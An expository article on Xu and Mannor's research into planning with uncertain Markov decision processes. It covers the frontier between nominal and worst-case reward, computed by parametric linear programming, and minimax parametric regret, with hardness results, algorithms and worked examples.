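# Xu and Mannor on the robustness-performance tradeoff and parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes

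## Planning with an uncertain model before 2006

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for planning a sequence of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. Planners use MDPs to decide when to replace a machine, how to route an aircraft or which treatment to give a patient. The standard methods find the best plan if the numbers in the model are right, but often they are only estimates. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor, then at McGill University in Montreal, studied how to plan with such estimates. In 2006 they computed every efficient compromise between reward under the best guess and reward in the worst case. In 2009 they judged a plan by its parametric regret, its shortfall from the best plan for the true numbers. Xu's doctoral thesis under Mannor, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (September 2009), contains both lines of work with proofs.

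### The model

An MDP has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. When the planner takes action a in state s, it collects a reward r(s,a) and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). An initial distribution α gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a medical example in which the states are patients' health conditions and the actions are the feasible treatments.

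A policy (Xu and Mannor also say "strategy") is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Policies differ in how much of the past they use. A history-dependent policy may use every state and action so far, a Markovian policy uses only the current state and the stage, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Grand-Clément points out that history-dependent policies can be hard to store, and that randomized policies are awkward to explain to practitioners, because a random number generator picks the treatment.

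A policy and a model determine the probability of every possible run of the system. The total reward of a run is therefore random, and the planner maximizes its expected value. If the process stops after a fixed number of stages, the total is a plain sum. If the process never stops, the sum may be infinite, so planners usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t stages from now by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every stage forever adds up to 10.

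When the planner knows all the parameters, backward induction solves the finite problem. At the last stage the planner picks the action with the highest reward in each state, which gives each of those states a value. One stage earlier, the planner weighs the immediate reward of each action against the values of the states it may lead to, and so on back to the start. In the discounted problem without an end, the same comparison has to hold in all states at once:

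v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, and it has exactly one solution v. If the model is known, a planner who takes a maximizing action in every state follows an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so remembering the history or randomizing can't improve performance.

### State-action frequencies

There is a second way to write the same problem, and both of Xu and Mannor's main results rest on it. Expected reward is an awkward function of the policy itself. The chance of reaching a later state depends on what the policy did earlier, so the formula contains products of the policy's own probabilities, and maximizing it directly is not one of the easy problems of optimization. The way out is to describe a policy by what it leads to. The state-action frequency x(s,a) is the expected, discounted number of times that the policy takes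 action a in state s:

x(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the policy is in state s and takes action a at stage t)

Each such visit earns r(s,a), so the expected total reward is the sum of r(s,a)·x(s,a) over all states and actions. With the rewards stacked in a vector r and the frequencies in a vector x, this sum is r·x, which is linear in x for a fixed r.

Not every vector x comes from a policy, because the visits have to add up. The discounted time spent in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else:

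Σₐ x(s′,a) − γ Σₛ Σₐ p(s′|s,a) x(s,a) = α(s′) for every state s′, with all x(s,a) ≥ 0

These flow constraints are linear equations and inequalities, so the vectors that satisfy them form a polytope, a flat-sided body like a cube or a pyramid but usually in many more dimensions. Every policy, including those that depend on history, corresponds to a point in the polytope. Every point also gives a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x(s,b) over all actions b. If that sum is zero, the policy never visits s, and any action will do. The corners correspond to stationary policies without randomness.

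A three-state example from Grand-Clément shows how to calculate the discounted time spent in each state. The process starts in a state s₀, moves to a good state G or a bad state B, returns to s₀, and repeats. Only G gives a reward, which is 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the planner always takes an action that leads to G with probability 0.8. The discounted time in s₀ is 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.26. The time in G is 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.26, about 3.79, and the time in B is about 0.95. The three times add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Since each visit to G gives a reward of 1, the expected discounted reward is also about 3.79.

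If the reward in G changes from 1 to an unknown r, the frequencies stay the same and the expected reward becomes 3.79r. Changing the probability of 0.8 does change the frequencies, because the transition probabilities appear in the flow constraints that define the polytope. The polytope therefore stays fixed only when the uncertainty is confined to rewards. This is why Grand-Clément gives state-action frequencies a central role when rewards are uncertain but no role when transitions are, and why Xu and Mannor's strongest results concern rewards.

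### Where the errors come from

Xu names three sources of parameter uncertainty: noisy observations, estimates from a finite number of samples, and models that oversimplify the real problem. Xu and Mannor mention another source, roughly specified parameters, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006). The nominal model uses the best-guess values of the rewards and transition probabilities, and the nominal reward P(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward under that model.

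Parameter uncertainty differs from the randomness inside a known model. A doctor who knows that a treatment works on 70% of patients still cannot say whether it will work on the next one. Expected reward accounts for this randomness, which averages out over many patients. But if the doctor has only seen the treatment work on seven patients out of ten, the true rate might be 50%, and treating a thousand more patients under the same policy would then repeat the error a thousand times. To isolate the effect of parameter uncertainty in simulations, Xu runs each policy many times under one draw of the parameters and averages the results, which removes the spread between runs (Xu's term is "internal variance").

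Sometimes only the rewards are uncertain. A driver may know the road map exactly but not how long each road will take. Xu also gives the example of a very large MDP that a planner has shrunk by merging states into groups. The transitions between groups are typically known, but the reward for visiting a group depends on what happens inside it.

In the early 2000s, planners usually computed the best policy for the estimated model and ignored errors in the estimates. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, argued that this can seriously degrade performance because the optimal policy is quite sensitive to the transition probabilities. Older remedies each had a drawback. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a finished plan suffers when the data change, but it does little to help find a better plan. Planners can also treat the parameters as random and maximize average performance over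 them, but this requires a probability distribution over the parameters, which, as Xu observes, planners rarely have.

### Planning against Nature

The robust approach requires the planner to specify only an uncertainty set, the set of parameter values the planner considers possible, without assigning them probabilities. The worst-case reward W(π) of a policy π is its lowest expected total reward over the set, and a robust policy is one that maximizes W. Researchers usually describe this as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, knowing that an imaginary opponent called Nature will see it and pick the parameters that minimize the policy's expected total reward.

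Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) showed in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* that finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard in general (roughly, no known method solves every large case in reasonable time). They found that the problem becomes tractable when the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. According to Xu and Mannor, every paper on robust MDPs up to 2006 also assumed rectangular uncertainty, in which the parameters of one state can vary independently of those of every other state.

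Rectangularity is what rescues backward induction. To value a state, the planner needs to know the worst that can follow from each successor state. If Nature's choice here places no limit on its choices later, the planner can work out those later worst cases first and separately, and then plug them in. Iyengar's technical report of 2002, the first version of the 2005 paper, gives the resulting equation. For a problem with finitely many stages, where U(s,a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s, it reads:

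V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · ( r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ) ]

Here the reward may also depend on the next state, and V(s′) is the worst-case value one stage later. The only new element is the inner minimum, which is a small optimization problem for each state and action. Iyengar's version of rectangularity is stricter than independence between states because it also lets Nature choose separately for each action. The planner again needs neither memory nor randomness under this condition.

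The inner problems take little computation when the sets are well chosen. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, used sets of transition probabilities that fit the observed data well enough, as measured by statistical likelihood. In an earlier conference version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they gave the extra computing time as a factor of log(N/ε), for N stages and a required accuracy of ε. They also proved that the planner does equally well whether it moves before Nature, moves after Nature or alternates with it.

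The rectangularity assumption may allow a worse case than could occur in reality. Suppose a journey has two legs, and the unknown wind direction determines which leg takes three hours and which takes one. The journey always takes four hours, but a rectangular set ignores the link between the legs and allows both to take three hours, for a worst case of six. Iyengar concedes that the assumption is not always appropriate and calls it particularly troublesome when the process has no end.

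Something similar happens when the system returns to the same state. Real transition probabilities may well be fixed though unknown, but the game with fixed probabilities seems hard to solve. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore let Nature choose again at every stage, which can make the worst case worse but never better. They proved that, with discounting, the gap between the two versions shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, so this form of pessimism is mostly a problem for short horizons. Their result does not apply to the wind example, where the link is between different states.

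### Complaints about the worst case

A robust policy guarantees that its expected reward will not fall below the computed figure, provided the true parameters lie in the uncertainty set. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the robust policy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal policy, even when they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty. But a robust policy is designed to optimize worst-case travel time, and the result does not show how much longer trips take under it on a normal day. Xu and Mannor criticized robust policies on this point in 2006, making four complaints.

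The robust solution may be too conservative, giving mediocre results under all possible parameters. Long sequences of decisions make this worse, since errors in different parameters tend to cancel out, as Xu notes, but in the worst case they all reduce the total reward. For example, if each of a hundred stages has a reward between 0 and 2, the worst-case total is 0. If the true values vary independently around 1, the total will be close to 100.

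Xu and Mannor's second complaint is that the quality of the solution depends heavily on the exact uncertainty set, which planners often choose by an ad hoc rule. This complaint applies less to Iyengar or to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who derive their sets from data at a stated confidence level. But the planner still has to choose that level, and there is no data to derive a set from when a parameter is based on a rough specification.

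The nominal parameters may also be close to the true ones, and then performance under the nominal model is valuable evidence about real performance. Worst-case analysis ignores this evidence and treats the nominal model as one more member of the uncertainty set. Xu later pointed out that replacing a convex uncertainty set with its boundary leaves the robust solution unchanged, so the moderate possibilities inside the set, which are often the likely ones, have no influence on the plan.

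Finally, there is a tradeoff between nominal and worst-case reward. Maximizing one may greatly reduce the other, but a planner who gives up a little of both may find a policy that does well enough on each. This seems the most constructive of the four complaints because it suggests what to compute instead.

An obvious fix is to keep the robust method but shrink the uncertainty set by leaving out the most extreme parameter values. Xu calls this the standard remedy, but objects that it gives up the guarantee that made the method attractive. The computed worst case no longer covers the excluded values, so the loss has no guaranteed limit if one of them turns out to be true. Shrinking the set also makes the planner less cautious about the values that remain.

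A small example from Xu's thesis shows the conflict. A planner must choose once between two actions. Action A yields a reward between 0 and 3, and action B yields a reward between 1 and 2. The thesis gives only these ranges, but suppose also that the best guess is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. A nominal planner compares the best guesses and picks A, while a robust planner compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0 and 1, and picks B.

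## 2006: computing every efficient compromise between nominal and worst-case reward

The nominal planner who picks action A and the robust planner who picks B each ignore one of the two criteria. Xu and Mannor (2006), in a paper for the machine learning conference NIPS, combined the criteria with a tradeoff weight λ between 0 and 1. For each λ they looked for a policy π that maximizes

λP(π) + (1 − λ)W(π)

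Setting λ = 1 gives nominal planning, and λ = 0 gives robust planning. Xu and Mannor solved the problem for every λ at once because they saw no good general way to choose the weight in advance. Xu compares the planner to someone buying insurance, who pays a small premium to cover a rare but large loss and wants to see several offers before choosing.

### Why a weighted sum is enough

A policy is Pareto efficient when no other policy is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. The 2006 paper instead calls a policy efficient if it has the highest P among all policies with the same W. Taken literally, this definition includes some policies that are worse than another on both criteria. Suppose the planner has a third action C, with a reward between −1 and 1 and a best guess of 0. Always choosing C is the only policy whose worst-case reward is −1, so it counts as efficient even though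 A is better on both criteria. Xu and Mannor's theorem is that every efficient policy maximizes the weighted sum for some λ. Always choosing C doesn't maximize it for any λ, so the theorem needs the standard definition.

The proof uses state-action frequencies. When only the rewards are uncertain, the polytope of possible frequency vectors x is fixed, P is linear in x, and W is the minimum of r·x over all possible reward vectors r. Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies. The nominal reward of this mixture is the average of the two nominal rewards. Its worst-case reward is at least the average of the two worst-case rewards, because nature must choose one reward vector for the whole mixture instead of one for each policy. W is therefore concave in x.

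If we plot every policy as a point (P, W) and add all the points that are worse, we get a convex region, one without dents. At any point on its efficient edge, the Pareto frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives a λ for which the policy at that point is optimal. If the region had dents, maximizing a weighted sum would miss the efficient policies inside them.

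Conversely, every policy that maximizes the sum for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is efficient. At λ = 1 the worst-case reward has no weight, so if several policies tie on nominal reward, the planner must pick the one with the highest W. At λ = 0 the planner must pick the one with the highest P among policies that tie on worst-case reward.

In the example with only A and B, A is the point (2, 0) and B is (1.5, 1). The weighted sum is 2λ for A and 1 + 0.5λ for B, so B scores higher when λ is below 2/3 and A scores higher when it is above. At λ = 2/3 both score 4/3, and so does every mixture of them. The frontier is the straight segment between the two points. A planner who wants the midpoint (1.75, 0.5) has to choose each action half the time, and would not find this mixture by trying λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, which give pure B and pure A.

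With uncertain rewards, the weighted sum also equals the worst-case reward over a smaller uncertainty set. In this set, each possible reward vector r moves towards the best guess r̄ and becomes λr̄ + (1 − λ)r. At λ = 2/3, A's range shrinks from 0–3 to 4/3–7/3 and B's from 1–2 to 4/3–5/3, so a robust planner would be indifferent between them. A planner could therefore also find Xu and Mannor's policies by shrinking the uncertainty set, the remedy that Xu criticized for giving up the guarantee. But Xu and Mannor's method also computes each policy's worst-case reward over the full set, so the planner knows what guarantee remains.

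### The linear program

For discounted problems, Xu and Mannor assume that the possible reward vectors rₛ of each state s form a polytope Cₛrₛ ≥ dₛ, where Cₛ is a matrix and dₛ is a vector. Given the planner's frequencies xₛ in that state, Nature chooses rewards from this polytope to minimize rₛ·xₛ. The planner must therefore maximize a minimum, which is not yet a linear program.

Duality removes the minimum. Take any vector yₛ ≥ 0 with Cₛᵀyₛ = xₛ. For every reward vector that Nature can choose,

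rₛ·xₛ = (Cₛrₛ)·yₛ ≥ dₛ·yₛ

so dₛ·yₛ is a floor under the reward from state s. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that the highest such floor is exactly Nature's minimum. The planner can therefore choose the yₛ together with x:

maximize λ r̄·x + (1 − λ) Σₛ dₛ·yₛ

subject to the flow constraints on x, and Cₛᵀyₛ = xₛ and yₛ ≥ 0 for every state s

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary linear program. Only the objective depends on λ, so the feasible set is the same for every λ.

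If each reward has its own separate interval, the worst case is always the lower end of each interval. The problem then simplifies further to an ordinary MDP in which each reward is λ times the best guess plus (1 − λ) times the lower end. The extra variables are useful when rewards are linked. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a state has two actions whose unknown rewards are between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1. Either action alone may earn nothing, but choosing each with probability 1/2 earns an expected 1/2 whatever the rewards are, so the robust policy has to randomize.

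Grand-Clément also shows that robust planning with uncertain rewards doesn't require rectangularity. One polytope can describe all the rewards together, and the same duality step still works. The polytope could include the link between the two legs of the windy journey, which would reduce the worst case from six hours to four. Xu and Mannor's assumption that states are independent is therefore stricter than necessary for this program.

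### Solving for every weight

The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the feasible polytope, improving the objective as it goes. Xu and Mannor use a textbook variant for parametric linear programming, which solves the program for every value of a weight in the objective:

1. Find the best corner for λ = 0, breaking ties in favor of nominal reward.
2. Record this corner. For each variable that is zero there and could enter the solution, compute its reduced costs, the rates at which the two criteria change as the variable increases. Stop if no variable would raise the nominal reward.
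3. Among the variables that would raise it, choose the one that gains the most nominal reward per unit of worst-case reward lost.
4. Increase this variable until another one falls to zero (a "pivot"), which leads to a neighboring corner. Go back to step 2.

If a move gains g units of nominal reward for each unit of worst-case reward lost, the new corner becomes optimal at λ = 1/(1 + g). Moving from B to A gains 0.5 units of nominal reward and loses 1 unit of worst-case reward, so g = 0.5 and A becomes optimal at λ = 2/3. The recorded corners and the mixtures of neighboring corners make up the whole frontier.

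The best weighted sum is a continuous, piecewise linear function of λ, but the optimal policy can jump. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) studied such jumps in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* and proved that the set of solutions within a small margin of the optimum changes continuously. A planner who accepts such solutions therefore has more choice near a switching point than the single recorded policy suggests.

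With a finite number of stages, Xu and Mannor use backward induction, but the value of each state is a function of λ instead of a number. This function is zero after the last stage. One stage earlier, the planner divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals on which all the next-stage values are linear, and runs the parametric simplex method on each interval. The solution at the end of one interval is also optimal at the start of the next, so the method doesn't have to restart. The resulting value is again piecewise linear in λ, so the induction can continue. Like the earlier robust methods, this backward induction needs the states to be independent. The paper also gives a linear program for the long-run average reward, under a condition on the transitions.

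Solving for one λ is easy, but the frontier can have a great many corners. Istace and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Murty, who constructed linear programs with 2ⁿ pieces, where n measures the size of the problem. MDPs are a special case and might have had far fewer corners, but even the problem of the driver with a known map and uncertain travel times can have many. According to *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010), Carstensen constructed networks with n junctions where the shortest path changes about n^(c·log n) times, for some constant c, as one weight varies. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n but slower than an exponential. The length of each road in these networks is a fixed positive number plus the weight times another positive number, the same form as a best-guess travel time plus a possible delay.

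Xu writes that exponential growth "almost never happens" in practice, but gives no data. The claim is plausible, since the simplex method is usually fast despite a bad worst case. A planner can also stop early or compute only a few well-spaced points. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) mentions several frameworks for approximating the solution when the parameter is in the objective, as λ is here.

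### The machine-maintenance tests

Xu and Mannor tried the method on one small invented problem, and Xu's thesis gives the settings. A machine has seven conditions, from 1 (new) to 7 (worn out). At each of 20 stages, the planner either replaces it at a known cost or keeps it running, in which case it moves to the next condition with probability 0.9. In condition 7, the planner has to replace it. The best guess for the running cost in condition h is √h − 1, and the true cost may be up to 2h/7 higher or lower. The possible error is larger than the best guess in every condition, so the true running cost can be negative.

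Each cost has its own interval, so the policy for weight λ is computed with a running cost of √h − 1 + (1 − λ)·2h/7. The second term grows with wear, which favors replacing the machine earlier. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0 raises the nominal cost from 16.79 to 18.76 and lowers the worst-case cost from 29.28 to 25.68, about 12% each.

The worst-case cost falls most per unit of added nominal cost when λ first drops below 1. A planner with λ = 0.9 accepts a higher nominal cost only if the worst-case cost falls by at least nine times as much. The worst-case cost can fall by at most 3.60, so the nominal cost can rise by at most 0.40, or 2.4%.

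In the 2006 simulation, Xu and Mannor drew the running costs 300 times from a uniform distribution over their ranges and calculated each policy's cost for each draw. They summarized each policy's 300 costs with a power mean, which raises each cost to the power α, averages the results, and takes the α-th root. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and with α = 1000 it is almost exactly the largest cost. Policies with λ close to 1 did well for small α and worse for large α. The best guesses of the running costs were their true averages in this test, so a planner who wants to avoid bad outcomes may prefer a lower λ even when the estimates are right on average.

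In the thesis, Xu reran the test with cost estimates that could be too optimistic. Xu drew each running cost from the upper half of its range with probability δ and from the lower half otherwise, with δ = 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0. For each δ, Xu drew the costs 300 times and averaged 300 runs under each draw. The nominal policy had the lowest mean cost at δ = 0.5, but its costs varied widely and its mean got much worse as δ rose. Xu found the robust policy too conservative even at δ = 1.0, and policies with middle values of λ gave a much better tradeoff. At λ = 0.9, the policy was much more robust than the nominal one, with only marginally worse mean performance.

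The results for the means follow from the design of the test. On average, a running cost drawn this way exceeds the best guess by (δ − 0.5)·2h/7. This is exactly the surcharge that a planner with λ = 1.5 − δ already includes, so that planner must have the lowest expected cost. The expected costs of the two extreme policies can also be worked out from the ends of the frontier:

| δ | Nominal policy (λ = 1) | Robust policy (λ = 0) | λ with the lowest expected cost |
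|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 19.3 | 20.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 0.5 |

The robust policy beats the nominal one only when every cost comes from the bad half of its range, and even then a middle weight does better. The simulation is more informative about the spread, and Xu found that the standard deviation rises sharply for the nominal policy. But all the costs came from the ranges the planner assumed, so neither test shows what happens when the uncertainty set is wrong. Results from one invented machine also don't show how much protection we get in real problems by giving up a little nominal reward.

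### When the transitions are uncertain

If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the argument from state-action frequencies fails, because each model has its own polytope of frequencies. Xu and Mannor show with a small example that the best compromise may then depend on the path taken.

The system starts in s₁ and moves to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. Under the nominal model, s₂ leads to a reward of 10, while s₃ leads to s₅. In the worst case, s₂ leads to s₅ as well. The planner chooses only in s₅, between a safe action that earns 5 and a risky one that earns 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. With λ = 0.5, the planner wants the highest P + W.

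Under the nominal model, the system never reaches s₅ through s₂, so the choice after s₂ affects only the worst-case reward, and the safe action is better (5 against 4). If the system comes through s₃, the choice affects both criteria, and the risky action is better (8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10). The best policy therefore takes the safe action after s₂ and the risky action after s₃. It has P = 9 and W = 4.5, a total of 13.5.

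A policy without memory must play safe with the same probability q on both paths. It gets P = 9 − 1.5q and W = 4 + q, so its total is 13 − 0.5q, which reaches its maximum of 13 when the policy always takes the risk (q = 0). The policy with memory has the same nominal reward as this one and a higher worst-case reward, so it is better even without any weighting.

The uncertainty here is rectangular and neither criterion needs memory on its own, but memory helps with their sum. The two models assign different probabilities to the same path, so the path shows which model the next choice matters for. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for any finite number of models with the same transition probabilities, stationary policies can achieve every possible combination of rewards. If the transitions differ, the planner may need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples with two models, a policy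 that earns 2/3 under the first can earn up to 10/3 under the second with memory, but only 8/3 if it is stationary.

In the abstract of the 2006 paper, Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem is "in general not tractable", but in the body they say only that memory could make it intractable. The example proves just that the planner needs memory, and here remembering a single fact is enough. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of stages, which is a reason to expect difficulty, but a hardness proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm.

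Later work on a related problem suggests that the worry was reasonable. In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) looked for one policy that does well across several models, judged for example by its average or worst performance. They report that earlier methods, which relied on mixed-integer programming, could handle only small instances.

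## 2009: judging a policy by its parametric regret

An investor who earns 5% has done well if the market fell and badly if it rose by 20%. The two criteria on the 2006 frontier, nominal and worst-case reward, measure only the policy's own reward, without any such comparison. Xu and Mannor proposed a comparative criterion, parametric regret, in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009), and Xu's thesis gives the proofs.

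### Regret against the best policy in hindsight

Let P*(r) be the expected total reward of the best policy for the reward vector r. If r is the true vector, the parametric regret of a policy π with state-action frequencies x is P*(r) − r·x. The maximum regret of the policy is the largest such gap over the uncertainty set:

G(π) = max over possible r of [ P*(r) − r·x ]

A minimax-regret policy minimizes G. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace the minimax-regret criterion to Leonard Savage, who suggested but did not endorse it.

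Regret excludes losses that are the same for every policy. If a recession would lower every policy's reward by 10, each policy's worst-case reward falls by 10, but its regret doesn't change.

Regret means something different in online learning, where it compares the reward a learning algorithm collects over time with that of the best policy. A learner can slow the growth of this regret by exploring. Xu and Mannor's planner fixes a policy before the run and can't adapt it to the rewards observed, so parametric regret measures the reward lost by not knowing the parameters when planning. They assume that the transitions are known and that the possible reward vectors form a bounded polytope. Xu says they limited the uncertainty to rewards partly because anything more general would take too much computation.

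In the example with two actions, A yields a reward between 0 and 3, and B yields a reward between 1 and 2. Always choosing A has a maximum regret of 2, which occurs when A yields 0 and B yields 2. Always choosing B also has a maximum regret of 2, which occurs when A yields 3 and B yields 1. If the planner chooses A with probability q, the regret is at most 2q when B is better and at most 2(1 − q) when A is better. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at q = 1/2, so the minimax-regret policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 and has a maximum regret of 1. Its worst-case expected reward is 0.5, compared with 1 for always choosing B.

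The planner has to randomize here, even though a robust policy never needs to when each reward has its own interval. But memory doesn't help, because regret depends on the policy only through x, and every history-dependent policy has the same x as some stationary one. G is continuous and the polytope of frequencies is closed and bounded, so some x attains the minimum, and that x gives a stationary minimax-regret policy.

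### Why maximum regret is hard to compute

For a fixed r and a fixed rival policy, regret is linear in x. G is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. But G is hard to compute even for one policy. Finding a policy's worst-case reward only requires minimizing a linear function of r, whereas finding its maximum regret requires optimizing over r and the rival's frequencies x′ together, and the product r·x′ makes that problem non-convex.

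Backward induction doesn't help either. Regan and Boutilier point out that it would let the adversary set rewards separately at each stage, which gives the adversary too much power.

Xu proves that deciding whether a given policy's maximum regret is at least 1 is NP-complete. The proof uses 0-1 integer feasibility, the known NP-hard problem of deciding, for a given matrix H and vector t, whether some vector u of zeros and ones satisfies Hu ≤ t. Xu reduces this problem to the one about regret.

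The planner first chooses between a sure reward of −1 and going on, which may lead to any of n states. In state i, the planner chooses between two actions that pay −uᵢ and −(1 − uᵢ). The planner knows only that the numbers uᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy Hu ≤ t. The better action in state i pays 0 if uᵢ is 0 or 1, and less than 0 otherwise. A policy that goes on can therefore earn 0 only if every uᵢ is 0 or 1. The policy that takes the sure −1 has a maximum regret of 1 if some vector u of 0s and 1s satisfies Hu ≤ t, and less than 1 otherwise. A fast method for computing maximum regret would therefore solve every 0-1 feasibility problem quickly.

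The constraints Hu ≤ t link the rewards of different states, so the proof leaves open whether the problem is easier when each reward has its own interval. It is easier in some problems without chance. A result in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) implies that the driver with a known map can find a minimax-regret choice in polynomial time if each road's travel time has its own interval and the driver may randomize between routes. A rival route either uses a road or doesn't, so the worst case is that the rival's roads take their shortest times and all others take their longest. Finding the worst rival is then an ordinary shortest-path problem.

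Averbakh and Lebedev proved that the minimax-regret problem is strongly NP-hard for linear programs in general, even with separate intervals. MDPs are a special kind of linear program, so this result doesn't settle whether the problem is also hard for them, but a short argument does.

The system starts at a random point in a network whose links have each been given a direction. At each point, action a may lead to any link that leaves the point, and action b to any link that enters it, with the same small probability for every link. Otherwise the run ends with no reward. Each link has an unknown reward between −1 and 1. Suppose the planner chooses between a and b by tossing a fair coin at every point. A rival that takes the same action at both ends of a link reaches it exactly as often as the planner does. A rival that takes different actions at the two ends reaches it either twice as often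 or never, and Nature can turn the difference into regret by setting the reward to 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

The coin-tossing policy's maximum regret is therefore proportional to the largest number of links that can run between the groups when we divide the points into two. Finding this number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. The example is symmetric between a and b, so coin-tossing is also a minimax-regret policy, and the smallest achievable maximum regret is just as hard to compute with separate intervals.

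### Three algorithms

Xu and Mannor give one algorithm for the general case and two polynomial-time algorithms for special cases. The general algorithm starts from any x. In each round, it finds the reward vector r* that maximizes the regret of x and moves x a small step in the direction of r*, which shifts the policy towards actions with high rewards under r*. It then replaces the result with the nearest point in the polytope. The step size shrinks as 1/n, where n is the round number.

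Finding r* is the NP-hard part. Xu uses a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The program chooses r, the values v(s) and q(s,a), and a switch z(s,a) that is 1 for one action in each state and 0 for the others:

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

q(s,a) ≤ v(s) ≤ q(s,a) + M(1 − z(s,a))

For the action with z = 1, the second line forces v(s) to equal q(s,a). For the other actions, a large constant M makes the upper limit too loose to matter. Together the constraints reproduce the Bellman equation for any r the solver tries, so the program can maximize P*(r) − r·x directly.

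Xu sets M to the largest possible reward times the sum of the discount factors, which is large enough if no reward is negative but can fail otherwise. In the MDP of the hardness proof, where no reward is positive, the formula gives an M of at most 0, and the upper limit then applies to every action. The planner can fix this by first adding a constant to every reward to make them all nonnegative. This raises every policy's total by the same amount, so no regret changes.

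The second algorithm applies when the uncertainty set has few corners, for example when it consists of three price forecasts and their mixtures. For a fixed policy, regret is convex in r and is therefore largest at a corner. The planner solves an ordinary MDP for each corner rᵢ to get P*(rᵢ), and then a single linear program:

minimize h subject to h ≥ P*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·x for every corner i, and the flow constraints on x

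In the example with A and B, the four corners require h to be at least q, 2q, 1 − q and 2(1 − q), which again gives q = 1/2 and h = 1. But separate intervals for 20 rewards have more than a million corners. The method also requires the transitions to be known. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is NP-hard for a finite list of models that may differ in their transitions, if the policy must be deterministic and memoryless.

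The third algorithm works with policies instead of corners. Xu shows that the planner can build a minimax-regret policy by mixing deterministic policies that are each optimal for at least one possible reward vector. Later papers call these policies nondominated. Given a list that includes all of them, a linear program finds the best mixing weights. It handles Nature's choice of r with the same duality step as in 2006. To shorten the list, the planner discards any action that is not optimal under any possible rewards. Xu notes that the list may still be long.

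Xu gives no running times, but Regan and Boutilier (2010) timed the third algorithm's linear program in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. They used random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions. The program took more than 100 seconds to solve once there were more than 1,000 nondominated policies. Their own method, which adds constraints one at a time, was much faster.

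The length of the list depends mostly on how many separate numbers determine the rewards. In MDPs with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of two nondominated policies when two numbers determined the rewards, and about 6,100 when eight did. Listing the 6,100 took about 22 hours on average. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, sped up the listing by orders of magnitude, but the list is still just as long. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier write that there are generally too many nondominated policies for the approach to be worthwhile.

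### Using regret to decide what to ask

In their 2009 paper, Regan and Boutilier independently developed a similar mixed-integer program, with a tighter M that also works for negative rewards. They studied uncertain rewards for a different reason. Rewards often stand for a user's preferences, and people find it very hard to put exact numbers on how much they like each outcome. The planner can reduce this kind of uncertainty by asking the user questions.

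Each question has the form "Is r(s,a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval. Regan and Boutilier choose which reward to ask about by multiplying the width of each interval by how often the current minimax-regret policy or its worst rival takes that action, then picking the largest product. The product is zero if neither policy ever collects the reward, however wide the interval is.

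In 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At the end, the intervals still had about 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty was irrelevant to the decision. Regan and Boutilier also tried choosing questions the same way but with the robust policy instead of the minimax-regret policy. After the first few questions, the regret-based method did better even on worst-case reward.

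They got similar results in a larger problem about dividing computing resources between two servers. It had 900 unknown rewards, and maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which on average covered only 12% of the rewards. They used a faster approximation of maximum regret here, because the exact computation is feasible only for small MDPs. The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly, so real people would probably have to answer more questions.

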